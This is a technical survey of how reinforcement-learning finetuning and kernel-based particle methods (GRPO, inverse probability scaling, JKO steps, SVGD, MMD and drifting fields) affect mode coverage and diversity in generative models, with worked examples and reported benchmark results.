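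The solution does not depend on the distance between outputs, so a better mode takes over just as quickly when the alternative is a completely different composition as when it is a near-copy. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) describe two pressures on the log-odds between two answers. The difference in reward drives the answers' probabilities apart, and an entropy term pulls them back towards equality in proportion to the current log-odds. With a KL penalty, the pull is towards the reference model's odds. With β = 0 there is no pull, and the log-odds grow without limit at a rate equal to the difference in reward.

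Reweighting also cannot create new outputs. *JKO-GRPO* (Kwon, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows that when β = 0 and rewards differ by at most 1, no output's probability can change by more than a factor of e^t by time t. At t = 10 this factor is about 22,000, so an output that the reference model gives once in a billion samples still appears less than once in 45,000 on average.

| | Transport | Reweighting |
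|---|---|---|
| What changes | Where the outputs are | How probable each output is |
| What the update needs | The slope of the reward | The reward of sampled outputs |
| Variance of a Gaussian mode at β = 0 | e^(−2κt) | 1/(1 + κt) |
| Log-odds between modes in separate basins at β = 0 | Constant | Grow at the rate of the reward gap |
| Outputs with zero probability under the reference | Reachable if an uphill path leads there | Never appear |

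The two flows measure time in different units, so the variance row compares the form of the decay and not its actual speed.

### Which algorithms resemble which flow

Training by reward gradients, as in DRaFT, is close to transport. Transport describes the movement of a single picture well, but it describes the whole cloud less well because all pictures share the network's weights. The fraction of pictures in each basin can therefore change in practice, even though it stays fixed in theory.

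Reward-weighted regression is the practical method closest to reweighting. It draws samples from the current model, weights each one by exp(αA), where α is a step size and A is the advantage (the output's reward minus the average reward), and retrains the model to reproduce the weighted samples. If the refit is perfect, the new distribution is the old one multiplied by exp(αA) and renormalised. Kwon and colleagues show that n such steps, with the advantages held fixed, give exactly the same distribution as the β = 0 flow at time nα. In practice the refit is imperfect, because training a network on a finite set of samples also changes the probability of outputs it has not seen.

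PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms, both make outputs with positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Both also clip the probability ratio between the new and old models to discourage large changes. GRPO draws a group of outputs for one prompt and computes each advantage as the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Because neither algorithm uses the distance between outputs, Kwon and colleagues interpret them as approximations to reweighting. They extend the argument to Flow-GRPO, which applies GRPO to models that turn noise into an output over many small steps. An idealised version of its update multiplies the density of finished outputs by the same factor, exp(αA), though the real algorithm clips ratios at individual steps and updates one shared network.

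The analogy correctly describes what information moves probability in PPO and GRPO. It is less reliable about the relative speeds at which probability moves, and this matters most when several answers are equally good.

### Why one of several equally good answers wins

Exact reweighting preserves the odds between answers with equal rewards. Ordinary gradient ascent does not. Suppose the model has one adjustable score, or logit, for each possible outcome, and a softmax turns these into probabilities. The slope of the average reward with respect to outcome i's logit is pᵢaᵢ, where pᵢ is its probability and aᵢ its advantage. As *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proves, the log-odds then obey

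d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

According to the paper's abstract, the log-odds evolve linearly in the reward difference, which is the Fisher–Rao result, aᵢ − aⱼ. In the theorem, each advantage is also multiplied by the outcome's probability, because the model samples common outcomes more often and so reinforces them more often. If two correct answers have the same positive advantage, the more common one gains probability relative to the other.

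Plain gradient ascent can greatly increase the odds between two correct answers. If they start with probabilities of 6% and 4%, and one wrong answer has 90%, exact reweighting keeps their odds at 1.5 to 1 throughout training. Plain gradient ascent raises the odds to 4.4 to 1 by the time the model is right 90% of the time, and to 12 to 1 at 99%. The odds keep rising as accuracy improves, but more slowly, because advantages shrink when nearly every answer is correct.

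Theoretical papers disagree about GRPO for this reason. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse it as gradient ascent on logits and conclude that the correct answer with the highest initial probability eventually ends up with all the probability. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use the exact Fisher–Rao geometry and find that GRPO leaves the proportions among correct answers unchanged, apart from sampling noise. Both derivations are sound for the update they assume. But language models don't have a separate logit for each answer, and their optimisers don't follow the Fisher–Rao geometry, so the size of the bias in a real run has to be measured.

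A KL term in the objective adds a restoring force that keeps the log-odds finite at the optimum, though they may be large. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* therefore goes too far when it calls collapse inevitable regardless of KL regularisation.

Sampling noise is a second cause of imbalance. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* tests this in a model with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and no KL penalty. Even when the three correct outputs began with equal probability, GRPO concentrated probability on one of them within 300 steps, and chance determined which one. When their starting probabilities were unequal, the collapse was faster and it was easier to predict which output would dominate.

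Rare answers also seldom appear in small groups. With eight samples per prompt, an answer with 1% of the probability appears in fewer than 8% of groups. In the other groups it receives no direct reinforcement and loses probability to the correct answers that do appear. The paper considers answers at risk when their probability is well below 1/K, where K is the group size, and treats their loss as practically irreversible.

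Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar model the noise with the Wright–Fisher equation, which population geneticists use for random changes in the frequency of a gene. When no answer has an advantage over another, the equation predicts that the probability of two samples coming from different modes declines on average at a rate of 1/B, where B is the batch size. Doubling the batch size halves this rate. Noise alone cannot change a mode's average share of the probability over many runs, so the chance that a mode eventually holds all the probability equals its starting share. This could explain why some runs in GX-Chen and colleagues' test with the numbers 1 and 2 settled on the answer that was less likely under the reference model.

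### Dividing the reward by the outcome's frequency

Inverse probability scaling, the remedy in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, divides each reward by the outcome's probability and so removes the extra factor. The log-odds then obey

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = (rᵢ − rⱼ) − (pᵢ − pⱼ)R,

where R is the sum of the rewards of all possible outcomes. The last term is a restoring force. If two outcomes have equal rewards, the more common one loses ground until they are level. The paper also proves that training converges to the reward-proportional target from any starting point.

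The practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. It divides the reward by this frequency, or by a fixed floor if the frequency is lower, and then runs GRPO as usual. The main test used HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems where several hypotheses fit the observations and the complete list of valid ones is known. The metric was the share of valid hypotheses recovered by samples from a finetuned four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. FlowRL, an earlier method, also aims to match a distribution to the reward.

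| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These are averages over five random seeds, and the differences are far larger than the variation between seeds. The differences are strong evidence of better mode coverage, because each valid hypothesis counts only once, however often the model repeats it.

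In drug design, IPS-GRPO raised the number of unique molecules with a reward above 0.80 from 5,695 to 7,371 on one task. On a harder task, where every synthesis step had to come from a narrow class of reactions, the number rose from 1 to 1,478. These counts show that the search was more productive, but not necessarily that the molecules were more varied. With MARA, for example, the number of unique molecules rose on one task while the number of structural groups fell.

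The method's results depend on group size in a way the theory does not fully explain. On causal graphs, the method recovered only 17.6% with groups of four, barely more than ordinary GRPO. With groups of eight, it recovered 27.5% with a low floor and 42.0% with a floor of 0.2. The higher floor weakens the correction for an outcome that occurs once in eight samples, so the milder correction worked better here. Groups of 32 gave worse results than groups of 16 at two of the three floors tested.

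A smaller experiment shows that a policy can keep covering every mode while losing spread within each one. Two destinations on a grid earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only seven to the other. GRPO collapsed onto the destination with more paths, even with an entropy bonus. IPS-GRPO, which corrects for how often each destination is reached but not for which path is taken, kept visiting both about equally often but used only a few of the paths to each.

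Counting is also easy in HypoSpace because a program can check whether two graphs are identical. Open-ended text and images have no such check, and in a continuous space almost every sample would count as a new outcome. The correction also doesn't carry over directly to methods such as PPO that learn a separate network to predict rewards.

### Why transport rarely crosses between modes

With β above zero, the transport flow eventually gives every mode its correct share. McBride, Khandagale and colleagues (2026), in *Wasserstein Gradient Flows and Forward-Only Diffusion Are Not Enough for Multimodal Sampling*, show why this can take impractically long. They start with the flow towards a fixed target p, whose velocity is ∇log p − ∇log q. Since q∇log q equals ∇q, putting this velocity into the continuity equation gives

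∂q/∂t = −∇·(q∇log p) + ∇²q.

The last term describes ordinary diffusion. The same equation governs Langevin dynamics, in which particles drift towards higher target probability while random noise perturbs them. Individual paths are random in Langevin dynamics and deterministic here, but the density evolves identically.

Such a particle can move from one mode to another only by climbing against the drift through a region of low probability, which takes a rare run of favourable noise. The expected waiting time grows exponentially with the height of the barrier, which is the drop in log p from the starting mode to the lowest point on the easiest route out.

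For the tilted distribution, this drop in log density is the drop in log p_ref plus 1/β times the drop in reward. If the reward falls by 0.1 between two modes, it contributes 1 to the barrier at β = 0.1 and 10 at β = 0.01. The lower β therefore makes crossing about e⁹, or 8,000, times slower.

McBride and colleagues computed the times for two normal distributions of equal width, one with ten times the weight of the other. The barrier between them grows with the square of the distance between their centres, and the predicted time exceeded ten million at the largest separations plotted. Simulated diffusion, run for ten units of time, recovered the weights only when the centres were less than about 0.87 apart, which is eight standard deviations. This limit was about the same in ten dimensions as in one.

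Two practical versions of the flow, SVGD and a method that learns each transport step with a neural network, failed at smaller separations. Running them longer barely helped, because their particles settle and there is no noise to dislodge them. A gradual sequence of intermediate targets didn't remove the exponential growth either, although McBride and colleagues tested only one common sequence and conjecture that the result holds generally. Their argument covers well-separated modes and doesn't establish how quickly a flow can redistribute probability between modes that overlap.

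Slow crossing is useful in finetuning because modes lose probability slowly, which preserves coverage while the flow is still far from converged. Starting from the reference model, transport quickly narrows each mode to roughly its shape in the tilted distribution, but leaves the mode's total probability near its starting value. At β = 0.01, two equally likely modes with a reward gap of 0.1 can stay near 50/50 for a very long time, even though the optimum almost eliminates one of them.

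Modes also refill slowly. If an update through shared weights empties one, the repulsion mostly spreads out the surviving cluster until the other forces balance it, and only a tiny share of the probability crosses the barrier to the empty mode. The spread within the surviving mode can therefore return to its full value while the other mode stays empty.

Under exact reweighting, a depleted mode can recover without probability having to move across the gap between modes. The KL term shrinks the mode's deficit in log-probability by a factor of e every 1/β units of time, as long as some probability remains. Training from samples loses much of this benefit, because a mode that never appears in a batch gets no direct signal to increase its probability.

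McBride and colleagues suggest combining local motion with nonlocal moves such as resampling, which copies some particles and deletes others wherever they are. Kwon and colleagues describe a flow that transports and reweights probability at the same time. But at β = 0, combining the two reduces diversity more than either does alone, because reweighting moves probability to the basin with the highest peak and transport concentrates the probability within each basin at a point.

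### Larger transport steps

A computer must follow the transport flow in finite steps. The steps that Peyré describes, which balance a lower F against the cost of transport, form the Jordan–Kinderlehrer–Otto (JKO) scheme. Each one minimises

F(q) + W₂²(q, q_old) / 2τ.

Here τ is the step size, and W₂² is the smallest average squared distance that outputs must travel to turn q_old into q. Mathematicians call this update a proximal step. Reward-weighted regression has the same structure, but its penalty is a KL divergence instead of W₂².

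If F is minus the average reward, each output can be treated separately. An output at x moves to the point y that maximizes r(y) − ‖x − y‖²/2τ. It moves a little way uphill when τ is small, but can jump over a valley when τ is large. For two peaks a distance of 2 apart, with a reward gap of 0.1, jumping from the lower peak to the higher one increases this objective once τ exceeds 20. Large steps therefore let outputs cross the valleys that kept basin shares fixed, and with no repulsion, every output moves to the highest peak.

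JKO-GRPO applies this idea to robot control. The models that Kwon and colleagues train take camera images and an instruction, and generate short sequences of movements from random noise. Each training update works as follows:

1. Sample a group of eight movements from the same situation and compute their advantages as in GRPO.
2. For each movement, score every member of the group by its advantage minus its squared distance from that movement divided by 2τ.
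3. Turn the scores into weights with a softmax, and take the weighted average of the group as the movement's target.
4. Train the network to send the same initial noise to the new target, while also applying the usual GRPO update.

With a very low softmax temperature, a movement's target is another member only if the gain in advantage exceeds the distance penalty. This gives the movement a direction without requiring the slope of the reward, which is unavailable when the only feedback is whether the robot succeeded. Varying the step size τ shifts the update between the two flows. Nothing moves as τ goes to zero, but as τ becomes very large, distance stops mattering, the weights become those of a reweighting step, and every movement gets the same target.

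On ManiSkill, a simulated pick-and-place benchmark, JKO-GRPO succeeded in 90.3% of new layouts after 400 iterations, compared with 84.7% for Flow-GRPO. The gap was larger at 200 iterations (89.6% against 79.5%). Part of that gap came from comparing movements at several points in an episode, but the transport term alone added 6.9 points. The transport term helped less when its targets were replaced with successful group members chosen regardless of distance. On two other benchmarks, LIBERO and MetaWorld, the average gains were one point or less. Each robot result comes from a single training run.

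These experiments show that one update can combine transport and reweighting, and that distances between outputs carry useful information, but they do not test diversity. Every target is an average of movements already in the group, so it lies within the region the group covers. The method also sets the KL penalty to zero and has no repulsion, so the theory predicts that it would narrow the outputs with enough training.

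A JKO step can include repulsion if F measures the distance to a broad target. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow*, minimise a divergence from a reward-weighted distribution instead of maximising reward alone. They estimate this target by importance sampling, which weights each sample according to its reward. Unlike the local slope of the reward, these weights indicate how much probability distant modes should have, but only for modes that appear among the samples.

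## How kernels push samples apart

A practical method must estimate the repulsion −∇log q from a batch of perhaps 64 samples. It cannot run the exact KL flow on them because that flow's diffusion term immediately turns a set of points into a continuous distribution, as *Regularized Stein Variational Gradient Flow* (He, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) explains.

Kernel methods work with smoothed densities. The smoothed target density p_h(x) is the average of the kernel k(x, y) over samples y from the target, and q_h(x) is the same average over samples from the model. The examples below use the Gaussian kernel with bandwidth h.

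### Stein variational gradient descent

Liu and Wang (2016), in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, asked which velocity field lowers KL(q‖p) fastest among all the fields of a given size that a kernel can generate. For n particles, the answer is

v(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ [k(xⱼ, x) ∇log p(xⱼ) + ∇_{xⱼ} k(xⱼ, x)].

The method repeatedly moves a set of particles, using the slope of log p at each one. It doesn't need the constant Z, because multiplying p by a constant leaves the slope of log p unchanged. For the tilted distribution, that slope is ∇r/β + ∇log p_ref.

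The first term, the pull, averages the slopes at nearby particles instead of using only the slope at x. The second term is the repulsion, which for a Gaussian kernel equals (x − xⱼ)k(xⱼ, x)/h² and pushes x directly away from xⱼ. The repulsion is zero when the two particles coincide, strongest when they are a distance h apart, and about 18 times weaker than its maximum at a distance of 3h.

Two particles are enough to show the balance between the terms. Let the target be a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, set h = 1, and place the particles at a and −a. Their similarity is k = exp(−2a²). For the particle at a, its own slope contributes −a, its neighbour's slope contributes ka, and the repulsion contributes 2ka. Dividing the sum by two gives a velocity of

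a(3k − 1)/2.

The particles move apart while k is above 1/3 and together while it is below. They settle where k = 1/3, which means a² = (ln 3)/2 ≈ 0.55. The pair's variance is therefore about 0.55, while the target's is 1. Without the repulsive term, the velocity is a(k − 1)/2, which always points inwards, and the particles meet at 0.

The bandwidth controls the size of the shortfall. In general, the pair settles at a² = (h²/2) ln(1 + 2/h²), which is about 0.27 for h = 0.5 and 0.90 for h = 3. As h goes to zero, so does the variance. Liu and Wang describe the same limit for any number of particles, where the repulsion vanishes and each particle climbs log p independently until it collapses into a local mode. A common rule sets 2h² to the median squared distance between particles divided by log n, so the similarity at the median distance is always 1/n. *Stein Diffusion Guidance* (Nguyen, Blondé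 and Kalousis, 2026) uses this rule to correct a diffusion model's samples during generation. In the two-particle example, the rule gives a² = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

With enough particles, SVGD does come to rest at the target, but it takes a different path from the exact flow. In the limit of infinitely many particles its velocity is

v(x) = ∫ k(x, y) [∇log p(y) − ∇log q(y)] q(y) dy.

The bracket contains the exact Wasserstein velocity, and SVGD averages it over the neighbourhood of x. Integration by parts turns the term with ∇log q into an average of the kernel's slope, which SVGD can estimate from samples alone. The averaging introduces an error that adding particles does not remove, which He and colleagues call a constant-order approximation. For example, if the exact velocity is 1 everywhere, q is standard normal and h = 1, the SVGD velocity is 0.71 at the centre but only 0.26 at x = 2, so outlying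 particles move more slowly than central ones.

Their regularised flow reverses much of this averaging. If T stands for the averaging operation and I for leaving a field unchanged, it replaces T with

((1 − ν)T + νI)⁻¹ T,

where ν lies between 0 and 1. Setting ν = 1 gives SVGD, and letting ν go to zero gives the exact flow. At ν = 0.01, a component of the velocity that T shrinks to 1% of its true size recovers to 50%. However, the extra factor is invertible, so the velocity is zero in exactly the same places as before. Applied to the two-particle example, the correction changes how fast the particles move, but they still stop at a² = 0.55.

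### The MMD flow

SVGD needs the slope of the target's log density. The MMD flow needs only samples from the target. The squared MMD compares average similarities within and between the two sets:

MMD²(p, q) = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)],

where x and x′ come from the model and y and y′ from the target. Arbel, Salim and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Gradient Flow*, derive the Wasserstein gradient flow of half this quantity. Its first variation is q_h − p_h, so the velocity is

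v = ∇p_h − ∇q_h.

Particles move towards places where the smoothed target density exceeds the smoothed model density. With N particles and M target samples, each step takes about MN + N² kernel evaluations.

The MMD flow differs from SVGD only in its pull, since the repulsion −∇q_h is the average of (x − xⱼ)k(xⱼ, x)/h² over the particles in both. In the two-particle example with h = 1, the MMD flow settles at a² = 0.59.

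The MMD velocity uses slopes of densities, while the KL velocity uses slopes of their logarithms. Since ∇log p_h = ∇p_h/p_h, the KL pull is the MMD pull divided by the local target density. The MMD force is therefore very weak where both densities are low.

The flow also stops once the velocity is zero at every particle, even if it is nonzero elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues show that the flow can end in a local minimum where q still differs from p. To address this, they add noise when computing the gradient, and in a simple example this version reached the target when the plain flow did not.

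### The drifting field

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, use attraction and repulsion to train a network f that turns noise ε into an image in one step. Their field at a generated sample x is

V(x) = E_p[k(x, y)(y − x)] / E_p[k(x, y)] − E_q[k(x, x′)(x′ − x)] / E_q[k(x, x′)].

Each fraction is a mean shift, the displacement from x to the kernel-weighted mean of the samples around it. The two copies of x cancel, so V(x) is the local mean of the real samples minus the local mean of the generated ones. A batch of real samples and a batch of generated ones are enough to compute a displacement for every generated sample. Training then treats x + V(x) as a fixed target and adjusts the network so that f(ε) moves towards it. The finished model does not use V when it generates an image.

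For a Gaussian kernel, each mean shift equals h² times the slope of a smoothed log density:

V = h² (∇log p_h − ∇log q_h).

The repulsion is therefore the same as in SVGD and the MMD flow, but multiplied by h² and divided by q_h, which measures how crowded the neighbourhood is. In the two-particle example, the drifting field and SVGD have the same resting points at every bandwidth.

| | SVGD | MMD flow | Drifting field |
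|---|---|---|---|
| Needed from the target | Slope of log p | Samples | Samples |
| Pull | Kernel-weighted average of slopes | ∇p_h | h²∇log p_h |
| Repulsion | −∇q_h | −∇q_h | −h²∇log q_h |
| Two-particle variance, h = 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Two-particle variance, h = 1 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Two-particle variance, h = 3 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

In preference finetuning, SVGD requires a differentiable reward. The other two methods don't, but they require samples from the tilted distribution, which nobody has at the outset. A developer has to approximate them, for instance by reweighting the reference model's outputs or by using preferred outputs as the attracting samples.

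The pull and the repulsion must also be equally strong for the model to match the target. *Kernel-Gradient Drifting Models* (Esteban-Casadevall, Carrasco-Pollo et al., 2026) shows that with pull of strength c and repulsion of strength d, the field vanishes when c∇log p_h = d∇log q_h, which makes q_h proportional to p_h raised to the power c/d. If the target is the standard normal distribution and the model is also normal, the model's variance settles at (1 + h²)d/c − h², or at zero if this is negative. With h = 1, repulsion at 90% of the pull's strength leaves a variance of 0.8, while repulsion at 50% leaves none, so the model collapses completely even though its training includes a repulsive term.

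Deng and colleagues measure similarity between features from a pretrained image encoder instead of between pixels. They set the kernel's reach with a temperature τ. In a small test model, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a distance between real and generated image features, was 10.62 at τ = 0.02, 8.67 at 0.05 and 8.96 at 0.2. Adding the fields from all three temperatures lowered it to 8.46. Their full-size model reached 1.54 on ImageNet. FID reflects both image quality and variety, so these scores don't show how much repulsion alone affects diversity.

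These models use a Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖/τ), whose slope is not proportional to the displacement y − x. This mismatch gives distant samples extra influence. With τ = 2, a sample at distance 4 has 22% of the kernel weight of one at distance 1, but multiplying by the displacement raises its contribution to 89% of the nearer sample's. *Gauss-Newton drifting extends natural gradient descent* (2026) cites a proof that the mean-shift field is not a Wasserstein gradient for any kernel other than the Gaussian. Esteban-Casadevall and colleagues correct this by replacing the displacement with the kernel's slope. For any kernel, the field is then ∇log p_k − ∇log q_k, where p_k and q_k are the densities smoothed with that kernel.

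### Does drifting follow a gradient flow?

Gretton and colleagues prove that if V is the Wasserstein velocity for some quantity F, then a gradient step on the drifting loss is also a gradient step on F with respect to the network's weights, up to a constant factor. Training would then steadily lower F. The obvious candidate for F is a KL divergence.

Cao, Wei and Liu (2026), in *Gradient Flow Drifting*, claim that Gaussian-kernel drifting is the Wasserstein gradient flow of KL(q_h‖p_h), the divergence between the smoothed densities. Their formula for the field as a difference of smoothed slopes is correct. The error lies in identifying that difference with the flow's velocity. When a particle at y moves, the whole blurred bump around it moves too, and the divergence changes across the entire bump. Gretton and colleagues give the true velocity as

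v(y) = ∫ k(x, y) [∇log p_h(x) − ∇log q_h(x)] dx,

with the kernel scaled to integrate to one. It averages the difference in slopes over the bump, whereas the drifting field takes its value only at the centre.

The two fields can differ substantially. For the two particles with h = 1, the drifting field is zero at a² = 0.55, but the true flow of the smoothed KL continues to a² = 0.85. So the proof by Cao and colleagues that drifting steadily lowers the smoothed KL does not hold. With a Gaussian kernel, the drifting field is still zero everywhere only when p = q.

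The KL interpretation holds for a modified procedure that adds kernel noise to each sample before moving it. Esteban-Casadevall and colleagues show that the field is then the steepest-descent direction for KL(q_h‖p_h), because the moving particles come from q_h. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation*, also describe drifting as the KL velocity evaluated at the smoothed densities. Their description is accurate for a flow of the smoothed density but not for the original samples.

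The algorithm that Deng and colleagues actually run is further from a KL flow. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Compute the distances from every generated sample to all the real samples and to all the other generated ones, leaving out its distance to itself.
2. Turn the distances into similarities and normalise them in two ways: for each generated sample across everything it is compared with, and for each comparison sample across the generated batch. Take the geometric mean of the two results.
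3. Multiply each attracting weight by the sum of that generated sample's repelling weights, and each repelling weight by the sum of its attracting ones.
4. Subtract the weighted sum of generated samples from the weighted sum of real ones.

Leaving out the self-comparison in step 1 strengthens the repulsion. A sample's similarity to itself is 1 and its displacement from itself is 0, so including the self-comparison moves the repelling mean towards x. In the two-particle example with h = 1, removing the self-comparison from the simple field gives V = 1.5a, which pushes the particles apart at every distance. The weights in step 3 reduce this push as the particles separate.

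Step 2 resembles the first stage of an optimal transport calculation. The Sinkhorn divergence measures the cost of carrying q to p, with an entropy term that blurs the transport plan, and subtracts half the cost of carrying each distribution to itself. Its exact velocity at particle xᵢ is

v(xᵢ) = Σⱼ W⁺ᵢⱼ yⱼ − Σₖ W⁻ᵢₖ xₖ.

This is again a mean of real samples minus a mean of generated ones, but the weights W⁺ and W⁻ come from transport plans. In the plan from q to p, every real sample must receive an equal share of the model's probability. The Sinkhorn algorithm meets this condition by rescaling the rows and columns of a similarity matrix until both have the right sums. Deng and colleagues' procedure rescales them only once.

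Gretton and colleagues analyse a closely related procedure, which they call the Sinkhorn proxy. It uses a Gaussian kernel and normalises the attracting and repelling weights separately. Under a technical condition, its velocity vanishes everywhere only when p = q. But the velocity is generally not a gradient, because it equals a difference of smoothed slopes multiplied by a factor Z(x) that varies with x.

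They give an example in the plane, with the target concentrated at (1, 0) and the model at (−1, 0). Around the point (0, 1), the field points right and weakens as y increases. If a particle goes around a small square there, moving right along the lower edge and left along the upper one, it gains more from the field than it loses. The field therefore can't be the slope of any landscape, because a walk around a closed loop must end at the height where it started.

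The proof does not cover every detail of the original algorithm, such as its omission of self-comparisons. Still, even the simple field is not a gradient with the Laplace kernel, and there is no reason to expect the extra weights to make it one. The practical method can have the correct resting point even if no divergence falls at every step toward it.

### Mixing divergences

Other divergences give other velocity fields. Cao and colleagues derive a family in which each velocity is the same difference, ∇log p_h − ∇log q_h, multiplied by a positive weight that depends on the ratio of the smoothed densities. They swap the usual names of the two KL divergences, so their "reverse KL" is KL(p‖q), usually called the forward KL. The family also includes the χ² divergence, which is the squared relative error of q, averaged over p.

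| Divergence | Weight | Where the model has 10 times too much density | Where it has 10 times too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, KL(q‖p) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forward KL, KL(p‖q) | p_h/q_h | 0.1 | 10 |
| χ² | q_h/p_h | 10 | 0.1 |
| Equal mix of forward KL and χ² | Mean of the two weights above | 5.05 | 5.05 |

They propose mixing the forward KL and χ² fields. They expect the forward KL term to keep samples sharp by attracting them to dense parts of the target, and the χ² term to prevent collapse by pushing them out of regions where the model has too much probability. The mixed field acts strongly wherever the model has too much or too little probability, but it cannot help where the shared difference in slopes is close to zero, because the weights only rescale that difference.

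In tests that moved particles towards two-dimensional shapes such as a spiral, the original drifting field and the MMD flow covered the modes but left blurred samples between them. The mixed field quickly reached all the modes and produced mostly precise samples. With the Laplace kernel, particles jittered near the data and distorted the centre of the spiral, while a Gaussian kernel avoided this.

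These comparisons use only pictures, with no mode counts or measurements of spread. Part of the speed may also come from larger steps, since the weight of an equal mix is never below 1. The correction by Gretton and colleagues also applies here. The mixed field is not the exact Wasserstein flow of the smoothed mixed divergence, although it is still zero everywhere only when p = q.

Gretton and colleagues ran a more systematic comparison, training small generators with six kinds of field on five two-dimensional datasets and repeating each run 20 times. After tuning, all six reached similar accuracy, and the width of the kernel made a larger difference than the choice of field. With the smoothed KL field, a kernel that was too narrow led to mode collapse, while one that was too wide erased fine structure. The exact Sinkhorn field tolerated small values of its smoothing parameter better.

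The gap between the KL and transport fields is also small on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues trained the same one-step generator for ten epochs with each field. On a Fréchet-distance score, where lower is better, Gaussian-kernel drifting reached 12.29 and a field based on Sinkhorn transport plans reached 12.58. Replacing the kernel estimates with mixtures of a few Gaussians improved the score to about 11.3 for both the KL and transport versions.

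## When kernel repulsion fails to keep modes covered

With a Gaussian kernel, the drifting field is zero everywhere only when the model matches the target. But the field can be far too weak to bring the two together when modes lie beyond the kernel's reach or when the space has many dimensions. SVGD has a further weakness because it evaluates the target only where its particles already are.

### Modes beyond the kernel's reach

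Gretton and colleagues work through an example on a line. The target and the model each consist of two point masses, at −D and +D. The target puts a share w of its probability on the left, and the model puts a smaller share u there. To correct the shares, some particles at +D have to cross to −D. The drifting field gives a particle at +D a velocity of about

−2Dε [w/(1 − w) − u/(1 − u)], where ε = exp(−2D²/h²).

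Here ε is the kernel similarity between the two modes. The field compares two local means, and both lie almost exactly at +D because samples at −D enter them with weight ε. The model has too many particles at +D, but this surplus does not affect a local mean.

With D = 2, w = 0.5, u = 0.2 and 2h² = 1, the modes are 5.7 bandwidths apart, ε is e⁻¹⁶ and the velocity is −3.4 × 10⁻⁷. The Sinkhorn proxy, which resembles the algorithm Deng and colleagues run, gives −5.3 × 10⁻⁷. Gretton and colleagues suspect that the original algorithm has the same problem.

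The Wasserstein flow of half the squared transport distance gives a velocity of

−2D (w − u)/(1 − u) = −1.5.

This is an average over the particles at +D. They hold 80% of the total probability, and 30% of the total has to leave, so 37.5% of them travel a distance of 4 while the rest don't move. If D rises to 3, the transport velocity grows to −2.25 and the kernel velocity shrinks to −1.0 × 10⁻¹⁵.

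Short-range forces can therefore preserve a mode but cannot restore one that has been lost. If an update pushes some samples a fraction of a bandwidth out of the left mode, the target samples there still pull them back strongly, but at a distance of several bandwidths the pull is practically zero.

SVGD has a similar weakness. *Particle-based Variational Inference with Preconditioned Functional Gradient Flow* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of SVGD with 1,000 particles on a mixture of ten clusters. Some particles got stuck in low-density areas, where the kernel-averaged force was close to zero, and SVGD missed some of the clusters.

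### Variance collapse in high dimensions

Zhuo, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Message Passing Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, ran SVGD on a standard normal target, starting the particles with five times the target's standard deviation. The particles settled around the right mean, but their variance was too small, and the shortfall grew with dimension. Dong and colleagues report the following figures for the same target, whose variance is 1 in every coordinate.

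| Dimensions | Variance per coordinate | Variance summed over coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.35 | 7.0 |
| 40 | 0.18 | 7.2 |
| 60 | 0.12 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4.0 |

The summed variance should equal the number of dimensions, but it does not grow at all.

One reason is that repulsion weakens relative to the pull toward high-probability regions as the dimension grows. An argument from Zhuo and colleagues implies that a neighbour at distance r pushes with a force of at most 2/(er). Changing the bandwidth h can't raise this limit, because narrowing the kernel makes the similarity between particles vanish and widening it divides the force by a larger h². Independent draws from a standard normal target in d dimensions lie about √(2d) apart. In 100 dimensions, a typical neighbour can thus push with a force of at most about 0.05, while the gradient of the log target at a typical particle has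 length 10. At the start of Zhuo and colleagues' runs, the pull stayed almost constant as the dimension grew, while the repulsion shrank.

Weak repulsion alone does not explain where the particles stop. If the particles were independent draws from the target, the average pull and the average repulsion would cancel in any dimension d. *Towards Characterizing the High-dimensional Bias of Kernel-based Particle Inference Algorithms* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2019) traces the collapse to noise. For a Gaussian target, the mean squared error of a single-sample estimate of the pull grows in proportion to d, while that of the repulsion falls as 1/d. SVGD reuses the same particles at every step, so the error never averages out. The same group's later paper, *Understanding the Variance Collapse of SVGD in High Dimensions* (2022), also links the collapse to this lack of fresh samples.

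We can calculate the size of the effect exactly for one arrangement. With enough dimensions, n particles can all sit at the same distance from one another, at the corners of a regular simplex. Each particle feels the full pull of its own slope, since its similarity to itself is 1, but it doesn't repel itself. For a standard normal target, the forces balance when the variance summed over all coordinates is

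((n − 1)/n) h² ln(1 + n/h²).

For n = 2 this is the earlier two-particle result. The sum never exceeds n − 1, however wide the kernel, and does not depend on the dimension. In 1,000 dimensions, 32 particles in this arrangement therefore have at most 3.1% of the target's variance. If the bandwidth makes the similarity between particles 1/e, the variance per coordinate is (n − 1)/((e − 1)d), which is 1.8% of the target's here. Ba and colleagues derive the same value in the limit of large n and d with n below d, and their experiments agree.

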